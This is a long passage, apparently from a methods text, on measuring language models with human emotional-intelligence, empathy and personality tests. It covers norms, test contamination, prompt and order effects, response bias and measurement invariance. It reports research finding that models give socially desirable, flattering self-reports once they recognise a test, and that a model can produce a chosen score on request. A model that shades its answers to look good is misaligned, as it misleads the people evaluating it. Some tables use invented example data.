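ChatGPT-4 and Bard each scored 97 out of 100 on the LEAS. Elyoseph and colleagues compared this score with French norms and found a z-score of 4.20 relative to men. If men's scores followed a normal distribution, about one man in 75,000 would score that high. But the norm sample included only 244 men, too few to show how rare such a score is. The data support only the conclusion that 97 is higher than nearly all the scores in the sample.

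A perfect LEAS score of 100 gives a z-score of 4.5 against those men, while a perfect STEU score gives 3.1 against the 200 Australian students. A model could therefore seem further above human level on the LEAS than on the STEU just because the LEAS maximum is more standard deviations above the average person's score.

Near the middle of the scale, tiny differences in raw score look large when converted to percentiles. ChatGPT-4's two runs of Reading the Mind in the Eyes differed by a single correct answer, which moved it from the 48th percentile to the 59th. Reports should therefore give the raw score alongside the percentile.

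Klein and Kovacs used an adaptive test, in which a program picks harder or easier items depending on the answers so far. This works well for a system whose level is unknown, but it can't measure ability beyond the hardest items. They expect models to outperform 100 out of 100 people on vocabulary soon, and say that test makers will eventually need items of superhuman difficulty. Test makers could use rarer words for vocabulary, but it is much less clear how they would write an emotional intelligence item that no person can solve, because people also have to decide the correct answer.

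### Best effort and ordinary effort

Human norms reflect how hard people tried as well as what they know. The STEM's instructions, printed in *Assessing EI*, tell test-takers to choose the most effective response, even if it isn't what they would do themselves or the nicest thing to do. But a student who gets course credit just for taking part has little reason to think hard about the test's 44 short stories.

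Paying people by the hour does not solve this. The adults in Schlegel and colleagues' second study earned about £9 an hour whether or not their answers were right. The researchers excluded anyone who finished in under 15 minutes, failed both attention checks or had an extremely low score, which removed only seven people. Three of the tests had the same items as in the original validation studies, so they show whether paid adults did worse than the earlier samples:

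- on GEMOK-Blends, the paid adults averaged 68% and the earlier sample 67%;
- on GECo regulation, 54% and 56%;
- on GECo management, 54% and 45%.

Nothing here suggests that paid online participants lower the human average, but neither group had a strong reason to do its best. Lane and Smith report that paying people for effort raises their LEAS scores. It might raise scores on these tests too, but Schlegel and colleagues did not vary the pay, so the size of any effect is unknown. A tester could measure it by offering half the participants a bonus for each correct answer.

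Models may get extra help, such as the several prompts that Wang and colleagues tried on the SECEU. A tester who wants to measure models' best performance should compare them with motivated people. For a claim about everyday behaviour, people making an ordinary effort are a reasonable comparison, but the model should then get an ordinary prompt and only one attempt.

### How to report the comparison

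1. Use people who took the same items with the same instructions and scoring. Say who they were, how many there were, when they took the test and what they got for it.
2. Give the model's raw score, the maximum and the percentile among those people. With access to the individual scores, count how many people scored lower. Otherwise, use the human standard deviation alone, and treat very high percentiles from small samples as "above nearly everyone".
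3. Give each model its own row, with its average and its standard deviation over runs. Report the spread between models separately, and never add runs to the number of people.
4. Say how often the answers to individual items changed. Klein and Kovacs's chatbots stayed between the 92nd and 96th percentiles in every session, yet they answered 14 of 33 repeated items differently from one session to another.

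In the published figures for GECo management, 97 paid adults took the same 20 items as the models and averaged 54%, with a standard deviation of 15 points.

| Model | Average over ten runs, % | SD over runs, points | Percentile among the adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 85 | 0 | 98th |
| ChatGPT-4 | 82 | 5 | 97th |
| Copilot 365 | 75 | 5 | 92nd |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 74 | 3 | 91st |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68 | 7 | 82nd |
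| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 67 | 3 | 81st |

Schlegel and colleagues report the six models' result as d = 1.90. It would be clearer to say that the models ranged from the 81st to the 98th percentile of 97 British and American adults, who were paid for their time and not for correct answers. The standard deviation between the six models' scores is 7 points. Claude's score varied just as much from run to run, and one standard deviation either side of its average covers the 68th to the 92nd percentile.

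## Checking whether the model has seen the test

Percentiles like those for GECo management reflect ability only if the models worked out their answers. If DeepSeek V3 had been trained on the items and their key, its score at the 98th percentile would only show that it had memorized them. The presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data is called contamination. Testers can seldom search for the items directly, because most developers of leading chatbots do not publish their training text, so they have to look for signs of memorization in the model's answers. Schlegel and colleagues do not mention contamination among the limitations of their study.

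### What the model could have read

Training on a document that contains both the items and the answers would compromise a test the most. For example, MacCann and Roberts's supplement includes the STEM's items and expert ratings of the response options. A model that remembered those ratings could pick the best option without understanding the story.

Items can also circulate without an answer key, for example in a copy of someone's online survey. A model trained on that copy might recognise the story about Surbhi's new job but would still have to work out what he should do.

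Finally, the model may have read papers about the test. Many articles explain what the TEQ measures and which answers count as empathic. Articles on appraisal theory could help a model with the STEU even if it had never seen the test's questions. On an ability test, this is closer to studying than to cheating, because a person who had read Roseman's theory would also do better.

### Asking the model to recall the items

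A simple check is to show the model the first half of an item and ask for the rest. *MedicalAgentsBench for complex medical reasoning* describes this check for medical exam questions. A program compares the model's text with the real second half, character by character. A close match is strong evidence that the question was in the training data, but a poor match is much weaker evidence that it wasn't, since a model can learn an answer without memorizing the wording.

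In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, Han, Song and colleagues (2025) ran related checks on 21 models and four popular questionnaires. These were the Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) on personality, the Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which covers manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy. None measures empathy, so the results are only a rough guide to what models know about the TEQ or the IRI.

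In one check, the team gave the model a questionnaire's name and an item's number and asked it to write out the item. They measured how close the model's version was in meaning to the original, with 1 for a perfect match. For comparison, they also measured how close a short definition of the relevant trait was to the original item. In another check, they hid the most informative word of each item, such as "reserved" in "I see myself as someone who is reserved", and asked the model to supply it.

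| Questionnaire | Similarity of recalled items | Similarity of a definition | Hidden words supplied, average model | Hidden words supplied, 10th-percentile model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFI-44 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 34% | 16% |
| PVQ-40 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 57% | 41% |
| MFQ | 0.17 | 0.30 | 35% | 25% |
| SD-3 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 31% | 18% |

The average model's recalled items were about as close to the originals as a definition was, so they are little evidence that it had memorized the test. But this check may be too strict, because a model could have memorized an item without its number. The hidden-word check is probably too lenient. Even one of the lowest-scoring models supplied 41% of the hidden words for the PVQ-40, presumably because the rest of the sentence often makes the word easy to guess.

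The models also varied widely around these averages. GPT-5 supplied 79% of the hidden words and Claude Sonnet 4.5 supplied 64%, while the largest Qwen3 model supplied 18%. GPT-5's recalled items had an average similarity of 0.56, well above what a definition achieves. It had clearly learned much of the wording, and a tester should assume that newer models have too.

Models could match items to traits almost perfectly (an average F1 score of 0.94, where guessing among five traits gives 0.2), which Han and colleagues also count as contamination. This is weaker evidence, because anyone who understands English can tell that "reserved" relates to extraversion without having seen the questionnaire.

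Models may be less familiar with translated items. In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) tested 37 models on Lithuanian versions of workplace questionnaires, and no model recalled more than 4.7% of the items word for word. How much a model recalled was unrelated to how closely its answers resembled those of real employees. The models may still have known the English versions, so translating a published test does not guarantee that it is new to them.

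A tester can also describe the test and ask the model to name it. *Generative AI emotion recognition from bodily gestures and vocal tone* did this with three models before testing them on a restricted set of emotional recordings. None showed specific knowledge of the set, though some recognised RAVDESS, a public collection of emotional speech and song.

To check the TEQ, a tester could hide a word in a statement, such as "irritated" in "I become irritated when someone cries", and ask the model to fill it in. The tester would then repeat this with newly written statements about empathy. If the model fills in the hidden word correctly much more often for the TEQ's statements than for the new ones, it has probably seen the questionnaire.

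### Rewording an item or changing its answer

Even if a model can recite the items, its score may not come from memory. To find out, the tester has to change the items. The example below keeps the five answer options from the STEU item about Alfonso, and the answers to the new versions follow from the same appraisal theory as the original answer.

| Version | Situation | Keyed answer |
|---|---|---|
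| Original | An unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace | Relief |
| Reworded | Marta's bad-tempered team leader has taken a job elsewhere | Relief |
| Made uncertain | An unpleasant supervisor might leave Alfonso's workplace | Hope |
| Made unwelcome | A supervisor Alfonso likes leaves his workplace | Sadness |

A model that relies on the exact wording should do worse on the reworded item. A model that has instead learned to answer "relief" whenever a supervisor leaves will pass that item but fail the two in which the answer changes. The tester should therefore count how often the model is wrong and how often it gives the old answer to a changed item.

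Changing the details of test items to check whether a model has seen them is easiest when the answer key comes from a theory. If a detail in a STEM item changed, experts would have to decide again which action is best, and a changed SECEU item would need a new sample of people to set its key. People should take the changed items too, because a model's score can also fall if the new wording is confusing.

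A small drop means little on a short test. If a model scores 80% on the STEU's 42 items and 70% on a reworded version, it has lost about four items. Treating the two versions as separate samples of items, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.8 × 0.2/42 + 0.7 × 0.3/42) = 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

The drop could easily be chance. Writing several versions of each item and comparing them with their own original gives a more precise answer.

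### What happened with altered false-belief stories

The best-known altered items come from research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others think and want. In a false-belief story, a character believes something the reader knows is false. In early 2023, Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 solved such stories about as well as nine-year-olds. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, then changed details in two of the stories.

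In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that she believes it is full of chocolate. Ullman changed the story so that Sam no longer had a reason to believe this, but the model gave the same answer.

| Version | Probability GPT-3.5 gave to "chocolate" |
|---|---|
| Original | 99% (correct) |
| The bag is transparent | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% |
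| A friend she believes has told her it is popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% |

In the other story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself. Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a high average. A machine that answers 100 questions like 5 × 5 but completely fails on 213 × 261 has probably memorised answers rather than learned to multiply.

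But failure on an altered item does not prove memorisation. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story one step at a time and found that models often failed to infer that someone who sees a transparent container also recognises what is in it. A model could make that mistake without having seen the original story. One of Ullman's results also depended on an accidental double space in the prompt, which he corrected in a later version.

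Writing new stories is another safeguard. For a later version of Kosinski's study, a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote 40 false-belief tasks. GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-olds do, according to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026). New stories make recall of exact items unlikely, but a model can still solve one with a familiar plot by following the usual pattern. The best sets of new items therefore include some in which the usual answer is wrong.

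New items can also end up in training data once researchers publish them. By 2026, Ullman's stories had been online for almost three years, so de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) wrote new ones on the same principles for *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*. Newer models solved most of them. On the ten questions about five of the stories, Claude scored 10 points when it reasoned before answering and 7 when it did not. DeepSeek R1 and Grok-3-mini scored 9, and GPT-5 scored 8.5.

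Almost all models failed on two other stories. In one, Adu puts a flower on a chest and leaves, and Lin moves it onto a suitcase. The keyed answer is that Adu will look on the suitcase, because he can see the flower there when he comes back. No model got any credit. Claude's reasoning described the story as a "classic false belief task" and concluded that Adu would look on the chest.

De Haan and colleagues think the models failed because they could not picture the room. Claude's remark fits the simpler explanation that it recognised a familiar plot and gave the usual answer. The story is also less clear than Ullman's version, which includes a sentence about the returning character looking around the room. Without that sentence, a reader could reasonably think the question is about where Adu expects to find the flower as he walks in.

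The emotional intelligence items that ChatGPT-4 wrote for Schlegel and colleagues are newer than the originals, but both are now public. *EmoBench* (2024) is one test with new items written for models.

### Comparing public and restricted tests

Schlegel and colleagues' scores allow a rough check of whether memory explains the models' lead over people. The full STEM, STEU and GEMOK-Blends are online, but the GECo's items are under copyright and the paper prints only samples. If the models had mainly remembered answers, their lead should have been larger on the three public tests than on the GECo.

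We can also estimate how much they would have had to remember. Suppose a model is exactly as skilled as the average person, who scores p, but remembers the answers to a share m of the items. Then

score = m + (1 − m) × p, so m = (score − p)/(1 − p).

For the STEU, m = (0.78 − 0.60)/(1 − 0.60) = 0.45, so the model would have to remember 45% of the answers.

| Test | Full item list online | People | Six models | Lead | Share of answers to remember |
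|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Yes | 0.52 | 0.78 | 0.26 | 54% |
| STEU | Yes | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 45% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Yes | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.18 | 55% |
| GECo regulation | No | 0.56 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 68% |
| GECo management | No | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 55% |

The lead was larger on the restricted tests, which counts against memorisation as the main explanation. Models might conceivably have memorised half the answers to a test that has been online for years, but they are less likely to have memorised over half the answers to both parts of the GECo. They also can't have memorised the whole STEM answer key, or they would have scored close to 100%.

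But the comparison is too rough to refute the memorisation explanation. There are only five tests, and they differ in much more than whether their items are online. Human scores also depend on who takes the test. The paid adults in the second half of the study averaged 54% on GECo management. Using their average as the baseline would reduce the lead to 0.21, and the share of items a model would have to remember to explain that lead to 46%, about the same as for the public tests. People's scores on the regulation part may also reflect their habits more than their knowledge.

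Copyright does not guarantee that the items are missing from the training data, since people can copy them and developers do train on copyrighted text. It also does not stop a model from learning the published theories behind the GECo's answer keys. The models would probably have beaten people without remembering any items, but memory may still have raised their scores on the three public tests. A tester could check this by giving the same model original and altered STEU items and comparing the scores.

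### Why a questionnaire's purpose matters more

A model can score high on the TEQ just by knowing that a statement measures empathy, because no answer is incorrect. On the STEU, knowing that the test measures emotion understanding doesn't tell the model the answer to a question, such as how Alfonso feels. The LEAS falls between the two. ChatGPT probably didn't get its high LEAS score by remembering scenes, since it scored 24 out of 25 on five new ones, but a model that knew the scoring rules could still raise its score by naming more emotions.

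Models can recognise a questionnaire from a few of its items. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, showed models items from a 100-item personality questionnaire. From five random items, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 what the survey was shifted its ratings in the socially approved direction about as much as showing it five items at once. The shift was similar with paraphrased items, so although rewording can stop a model from recalling a memorised answer, it does not hide the test's purpose.

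To test whether models could use this kind of knowledge on purpose, Han and colleagues told each model which score to aim for on an item. GPT-5 missed the target by an average of 0.10 points, while random answers on a five-point scale would miss by 1.73. This shows that GPT-5 can produce a chosen score, but not that it does so without instructions.

A questionnaire may also look more reliable than it is if the model can recognise what each item measures. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, found that established questionnaires contain explicit clues to the trait or value being measured, while models find the clues in realistic user queries and replies much harder to recognise. When they rewrote the questionnaire items to make their purpose less obvious, the models answered items about the same trait less consistently. A high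 Cronbach's alpha may therefore partly reflect the model's ability to tell which items belong together.

A test can also leave its purpose visible but make flattering answers harder to give. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, reduced such answers by having models choose between equally desirable statements. Writing a new empathy questionnaire in the TEQ's style would not have this effect, because the purpose of an item like "I become irritated when someone cries" is obvious even to a model that has never seen it.

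## Checking whether wording, order and role change the score

A model's score can change when the tester rewords the instructions, reverses the answer options or tells it to answer as a nurse. Repeating the same prompt does not reveal these effects. In *Heartificial Intelligence*, GPT-4o scored exactly 14 on the TEQ every time, and its STEU score had a standard deviation of one percentage point, but other prompts might have produced other scores. Few researchers have tested the effects of such changes on empathy scales, so much of the evidence below comes from personality questionnaires.

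### Rewording the instructions

*Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024) gives a simple measure. The tester presents every statement with three different prompts and calculates

prompt sensitivity = 1 − (statements with the same answer under all three prompts / all statements).

If a model gives the same rating under all three wordings to 21 of the IRI's 28 statements, its sensitivity is 0.25. Some of the changes in rating may be due to chance, since the models that Plisiecki and colleagues tested often changed their rating even when the prompt stayed the same. The tester should therefore also send one prompt three times, calculate the same figure, and attribute only the excess over it to the wording.

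Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of the chance variation because the model then always picks the most probable continuation (*From Prompts to Constructs*, 2025), but wording and order can still change the answers. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues gave models two personality questionnaires at temperature 0, in 250 different question orders and with 100 paraphrases of each question. Even in models with over 400 billion parameters, answers to a question had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. In the four largest models they compared, paraphrasing added to the variation caused by reordering.

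The team concludes that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour, but a variation of 0.3 points is weak evidence for such a broad conclusion. If the seven statements in an IRI subscale each varied that much independently, the subscale total would have a standard deviation of 0.3 × √7 = 0.8 points out of 28. If they all moved together, it would be 2.1. People's scores on empathic concern have a standard deviation of about 4, so even the larger figure would make a comparison with people less precise but not meaningless.

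### Reversing the answer options

In *R.U.Psycho?*, Schelb, Garcia and colleagues (2025) gave three models the Beck Depression Inventory, which has 21 questions with four options each, numbered 0 to 3. In the normal order, GPT-4o mini scored in the range for a mild mood disturbance and a Llama model scored in the range for moderate depression. When the researchers reversed the options and converted the answers back to the original scale, both scores fell into lower severity categories, while a Qwen model's score rose slightly.

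They reversed the order and renumbered the options at the same time, so either change could explain the result. A model might tend to pick the first option or low numbers. To separate the two effects on the TEQ, a tester can make one version that prints "always" first but keeps its value at 4, and another that changes only the numbers.

### One statement at a time or all together

Salecha and colleagues varied how many of 100 personality statements a model saw in each prompt, starting a new conversation for every batch. GPT-4 described itself much more favourably when it saw 20 statements at once.

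| Trait | 1 statement per prompt | 20 statements per prompt | Shift in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | 1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | 1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | 0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | 1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | 1.11 |

The researchers attribute this to social desirability bias, the tendency to give answers others would approve of. The bias grew once the models could recognise the test. Question order and temperature made little difference.

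Agreeing with everything cannot explain the whole shift. The researchers also tested the model with every statement reversed, where simply agreeing more would have given it worse scores on most traits. GPT-4's answers still moved in the socially approved direction, although the shift fell to 0.54 standard deviations.

The approved answers on an empathy questionnaire are at least as obvious, so the number of statements per prompt probably matters there too. Showing the whole scale at once may have raised the empathy scores that Huang and colleagues reported. Answers to statements shown one at a time aren't necessarily more truthful, though. GPT-4's scores from single statements were mostly close to the midpoint of 3, and Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* that a model can get such a score by giving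 every statement the same rating. This is also possible on the TEQ.

### Agreeing or disagreeing with everything

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, describe how to separate a trait from a general tendency to agree or disagree. Let F be a model's average rating of the ordinary statements, R its average rating of the reverse-keyed ones before reversal, and m the midpoint of the scale. Then

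trait = m + (F − R)/2

bias = (F + R)/2 − m.

Suppose a model's ratings on the IRI's empathic concern scale, which has a midpoint of 2, average 3.5 for the ordinary statements and 1.5 for the reverse-keyed ones. Its trait estimate is 3.0 and its bias is 0.5, a mild tendency to agree. A model that answers 4 to everything has a bias of 2 and a trait estimate of 2, the midpoint, because its answers contain no information about empathy.

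How much the bias changes the total score depends on how evenly a scale balances ordinary and reverse-keyed statements. The TEQ has eight of each, so a bias of 0.5 per statement cancels out. The empathic concern scale has four ordinary statements and three reverse-keyed ones, so the same bias adds 0.5 points. The perspective taking scale has five and two, so the bias adds 1.5 points.

Meyer and colleagues gave a 300-item personality questionnaire to 56 models, one item per conversation, and compared their answers with those of 20,993 people. People who agreed with statements such as "I worry about things" tended to reject reverse-keyed ones such as "I keep my cool" (a correlation of −.82 for neuroticism). Models that gave high ratings to one kind tended to give high ratings to the other as well (+.68). The team calculated that response bias accounted for 81–90% of the differences between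 models and 9–16% of those between people.

These percentages describe differences between models and do not mean that 85% of any one model's score is bias. Five of the 56 models gave the same number to every item. Leaving them out weakened the correlations but did not change their direction.

Bias can also make a scale look reliable. Across 29 questionnaires and behavioural tasks given to models, those with few or no reverse-keyed items had Cronbach's alphas of .85 to .96, while balanced ones had consistency around zero. A high alpha on the IRI's perspective taking scale would therefore be less convincing than the same alpha on the TEQ, which is balanced.

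Meyer and colleagues' results are compatible with Salecha and colleagues', even though flattering answers would show up as trait, not bias. Meyer and colleagues mainly presented items one at a time, which is when GPT-4's answers were least flattering, and a shift that all models share doesn't add to the differences between them. Agreement bias and flattering answers can therefore both distort a model's score, and balancing the statements only deals with agreement bias.

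### Language, reasoning and model updates

Translating a question can change its meaning. In *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, Tian (2026) asked seven models in English and Chinese to rate "a human" and "an AI system" on eight qualities. The models tended to rate humans as more emotionally perceptive, but this result depended on the language. The Chinese phrase for "emotionally perceptive" stressed consideration for others, so the difference may come from the translation rather than from how the models behave in Chinese. Translating the items back into English, as Tian did, helps find such cases.

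Letting a model reason before it answers changes scores in ways that are hard to predict. Tosato and colleagues found that answers to personality items varied more from run to run when models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.1, reasoned first. They suggest that a model finds different justifications each time and so reaches different ratings. On an ability test, reasoning could help the model ignore irrelevant details, so a tester should report scores with and without it. Reasoning can also use up the length limit before the model answers. When Tian allowed only 12 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer, two reasoning models returned almost nothing but blanks for this reason.

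Updates can alter a model without the tester noticing. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compared the style of successive models' replies on 40 traits, such as complimenting the user's question. The largest difference between releases averaged 0.26 for ChatGPT models and 0.13 for both Gemini and Anthropic models. But *From Prompts to Constructs* reports that GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on personality questionnaires stayed stable for about four months across two versions.

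A tester who uses a model with downloadable weights can still run it after a hosting service withdraws it. The service that hosted Tian's seven models withdrew all of them within about two months, but Tian downloaded the same versions and ran them elsewhere. The average differences between human and AI ratings in the new run correlated at .98 with those in the earlier run.

### Are newer models steadier?

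Larger and newer models mostly answer more consistently when only the wording or order changes. Tosato and colleagues found less variation in larger models, but these models also gave more extreme ratings, and ratings near the end of the scale have less room to vary. *Personality testing of large language models* (Bodroža, Dinić and Bojić, 2024) tested seven models at two points in time and found higher agreement between answers for Llama 3 and GPT-4o than for GPT-4.

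Agreement bias is also smaller in the best models, but has not disappeared. In Meyer and colleagues' study it averaged 0.23 for ten proprietary models and 0.48 for 46 open-weight ones, compared with 0.09 for the average person. The profiles of Claude Opus and GPT-5.4 still changed noticeably depending on whether the researchers scored only the ordinary items or only the reverse-keyed ones.

Social desirability bias, by contrast, was larger in the newer model of each family that Salecha and colleagues tested. Going from one statement per prompt to ten shifted scores by 0.18 human standard deviations in Llama 2 and 0.98 in Llama 3, and by 0.48 in GPT-3.5 and 1.06 in GPT-4. These models are now old and the trend may not have continued, but a more capable model is at least better able to recognise a test.

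### Telling the model who to be

Role prompts can greatly change self-reports. *Natural Language Processing Psychometrics* (2026) cites earlier work in which assigning a persona had little effect on how models labelled texts but explained a sizeable share of the variation in their survey answers. But the role has to contain relevant information. Schelb and colleagues found few differences when they gave models only a title and a surname, such as "Ms." with a Hispanic name. When Tosato and colleagues told models to answer as a person with antisocial traits, scores for positive traits fell and scores for negative traits rose.

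Roles can affect ability scores too. *Why We Feel* (2025) reports that models did better on a test of emotional reasoning when told they were emotion experts, and often did worse than with no role when told they were architecture experts. Starting the STEU with "You are an expert in emotions" could therefore raise a model's score.

Information about the user can also change the score. *The Personalization Trap* gave 15 models 33 STEU questions whose answers, according to human annotators, should not depend on who was asking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 90.9% right without a user profile, 80.1% with profiles of wealthy, well-connected users in its memory, and 77.4% with profiles of disadvantaged users. Llama 3.2 90B got 84.8%, 64.9% and 62.2% in the same three conditions. Two small models, Qwen3 4B and Ministral 8B, did not get worse when given profiles.

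Claude's scores for the two kinds of user differ by less than one question out of 33, although the researchers emphasise this gap. Adding any profile lowered its score by three to five questions. A chatbot tested through an account with memory switched on may therefore score lower than it would in a clean conversation.

In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) gave 18 models personality questionnaires with 1,250 variations of the prompt. The variations combined different instructions and response scales with roles described in 50 short biographies, which included details such as a love of Halloween or a job in an animal shelter. Larger models trained to follow instructions gave more reliable and valid results. The team could also raise or lower a trait in nine steps by adding adjectives, and this changed the social media posts the models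 wrote. A peer-reviewed version appeared in 2025.

The reliability figures in that study largely show how consistently a model plays a character across many questions, because they depend on differences between the 1,250 prompts. The study is nevertheless sometimes taken as evidence that models have stable personalities. Alpha could not be calculated for a model that ignored the biographies and always answered the same way, because its total scores would not vary, even though that model would be the steadiest. Serapio-García himself said in *'Personality test' shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, from St John's College, Cambridge, that models "can reliably change how they mimic personality depending on the user".

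### Measurement error or a different character

Changes in score can be measurement error. If five instructions with the same meaning produce scores from 20 to 26, the measurement is imprecise, and the tester can improve it by averaging over more wordings.

Unlike a change in wording or order, a role prompt asks the model to describe someone else. If a model scores 27 as a warm nurse and 20 as an average adult under every wording, both measurements may be precise. Their average, 23.5, would describe neither character, so the tester should report each score as a result for that combination of model and role.

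A model that can play a nurse may still have dispositions of its own, just as an actor who fills in a questionnaire in character does. The harder problem is deciding which answers are the model's own. Without a role prompt, the model still answers as the Assistant character that post-training produced. Meyer and colleagues argue that this default character matters most because it is the one people use, but they also say that what counts as an individual model is an open question.

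A model can keep describing itself the same way after it has partly stopped acting that way. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters of different intensity in long conversations. Between turns 6 and 18, the self-reports of the most intense characters changed by only 0.20 points, while observers' ratings of them fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points, depending on the prompt format.

### A plan for a 28-item questionnaire

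Suppose a tester wants to score one model on the IRI. The tester plans to use five wordings of the instructions, two orders of the answer options and three roles (none, "an average adult" and "a warm nurse"), with ten runs of each combination. This requires 5 × 2 × 3 × 10 = 300 runs, or 8,400 requests if the model sees one statement at a time. The tester fixes the model version, language and reasoning setting, and keeps the default temperature.

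The five wordings must ask for the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires prompt variants to keep the same task, answer format and scoring. A prompt that asks about a "functional analog" of feelings would therefore be a separate condition, not a sixth wording.

The next table shows an analysis of invented results for the empathic concern subscale. The first three rows use only the 100 runs without a role, in which the mean scores for the five wordings were 20, 22, 23, 24 and 26.

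| Source of variation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance between runs | Variance of the ten runs for each wording and order, averaged | 4.0 |
| Wording | Variance of the five wording averages, minus 4.0/20 | 5.0 − 0.2 = 4.8 |
| Option order | Half the gap between the two order averages, squared | (1.6/2)² = 0.64 |
| Role | Average for each role | None 23, adult 20, nurse 27 |

The subtraction in the second row is needed because each wording average comes from only 20 runs and would vary a little by chance. The three variances total 9.44, of which wording accounts for 51%, chance for 42% and option order for 7%. This split assumes that reversing the options has about the same effect under every wording, which the tester should check.

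*Hidden Measurement Error* recommends averaging over sources such as wordings and runs, and reporting the effect of fixed choices separately. Role is a fixed choice. The percentage of score variation due to role would mean little, because replacing the nurse with a heartless villain would increase it. The tester should check that the same role in a pair scores higher under all five wordings, and calculate trait and bias separately for each role.

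The split also shows how to spend a limited number of runs. The standard error of the average for one role is

√(wording variance/number of wordings + run variance/total runs).

| Design, 100 runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 wording, 100 runs | √(4.8/1 + 4.0/100) = 2.2 |
| 5 wordings, 20 runs each | √(4.8/5 + 4.0/100) = 1.0 |
| 25 wordings, 4 runs each | √(4.8/25 + 4.0/100) = 0.5 |

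A tester who used one wording 100 times would see only chance variation and calculate a standard error of 0.2, about a tenth of the real one. Depending on the wording, they might report a score of 20, below the women's average of 21.7 in Schaaff and colleagues' comparison, or 26, well above it. With all five wordings, the average is 23 and the 95% range is about 20 to 26. The model without a role then scores above the men's average of 19.0, but the tester cannot say whether it scores above the women's.

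## Testing whether the score means the same in models as in people

Averaging over wordings and runs makes a model's IRI score more precise, but the score could still measure something other than empathy. Psychologists can interpret a person's score of 26 for empathic concern because they know how people with high scores differ from people with low ones. To interpret a model's 26 the same way, a tester would have to show that the model's answers depend on empathic concern as a person's do. Psychologists run this kind of check when they take a questionnaire to a new country or language, and since 2023 several teams have tried it on language models.

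### Intercepts and loadings

The check starts from a simple equation:

item score = intercept + loading × construct + error.

The construct is the test-taker's level of, say, empathic concern, where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. The intercept is the rating that someone with an average level gives. The loading is how much the rating rises with each standard deviation of the construct. The error is everything else that affects the rating, including chance. For item i, researchers write

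xᵢ = αᵢ + λᵢξ + εᵢ,

where α has nothing to do with Cronbach's alpha.

A test has measurement invariance if the same equation, with the same numbers, describes every group. William Meredith's 1993 definition is F(x | ξ, g) = F(x | ξ), which means that once we know someone's level of the construct (ξ), knowing their group (g) doesn't help us predict their answers (x).

Suppose two statements about compassion, each rated from 0 to 4, have intercepts of 2 in both people and models. In people the loadings are 0.8 and 0.6, and in models both are 0.1. Leaving out the error gives these ratings:

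| Level of the construct | People's ratings | Total | Models' ratings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One SD below average | 1.2 + 1.4 | 2.6 | 1.9 + 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Average | 2.0 + 2.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 + 2.0 | 4.0 |
| One SD above average | 2.8 + 2.6 | 5.4 | 2.1 + 2.1 | 4.2 |

Comparing average totals would show no difference between people and models. But a total of 5.4 puts a person one standard deviation above average, while a model would need to be seven standard deviations above average to reach it through compassion alone. A model with that total almost certainly reached it some other way, for example by agreeing with most statements.

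Differences in intercepts can also distort the comparison. If post-training made models rate the second statement one point higher at every level of the construct, they would average 5 instead of 4 and look more compassionate than people.

Researchers test for invariance with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify in advance which items belong to which construct and check that this structure fits the answers in each group. Then they set more and more of the factor model's parameters to be equal across the groups and check whether the fit gets much worse.

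| Level of invariance | What the groups must share | What a tester can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | The general structure |
| Metric | Loadings as well | How the construct relates to other measures |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average scores |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Averages and the precision of the scores |

Percentiles and statements such as "less empathic than people" require the scalar level of measurement invariance. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) also requires this level, or a related version of it for ratings on a few fixed options.

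### A heart-rate monitor on a robot arm

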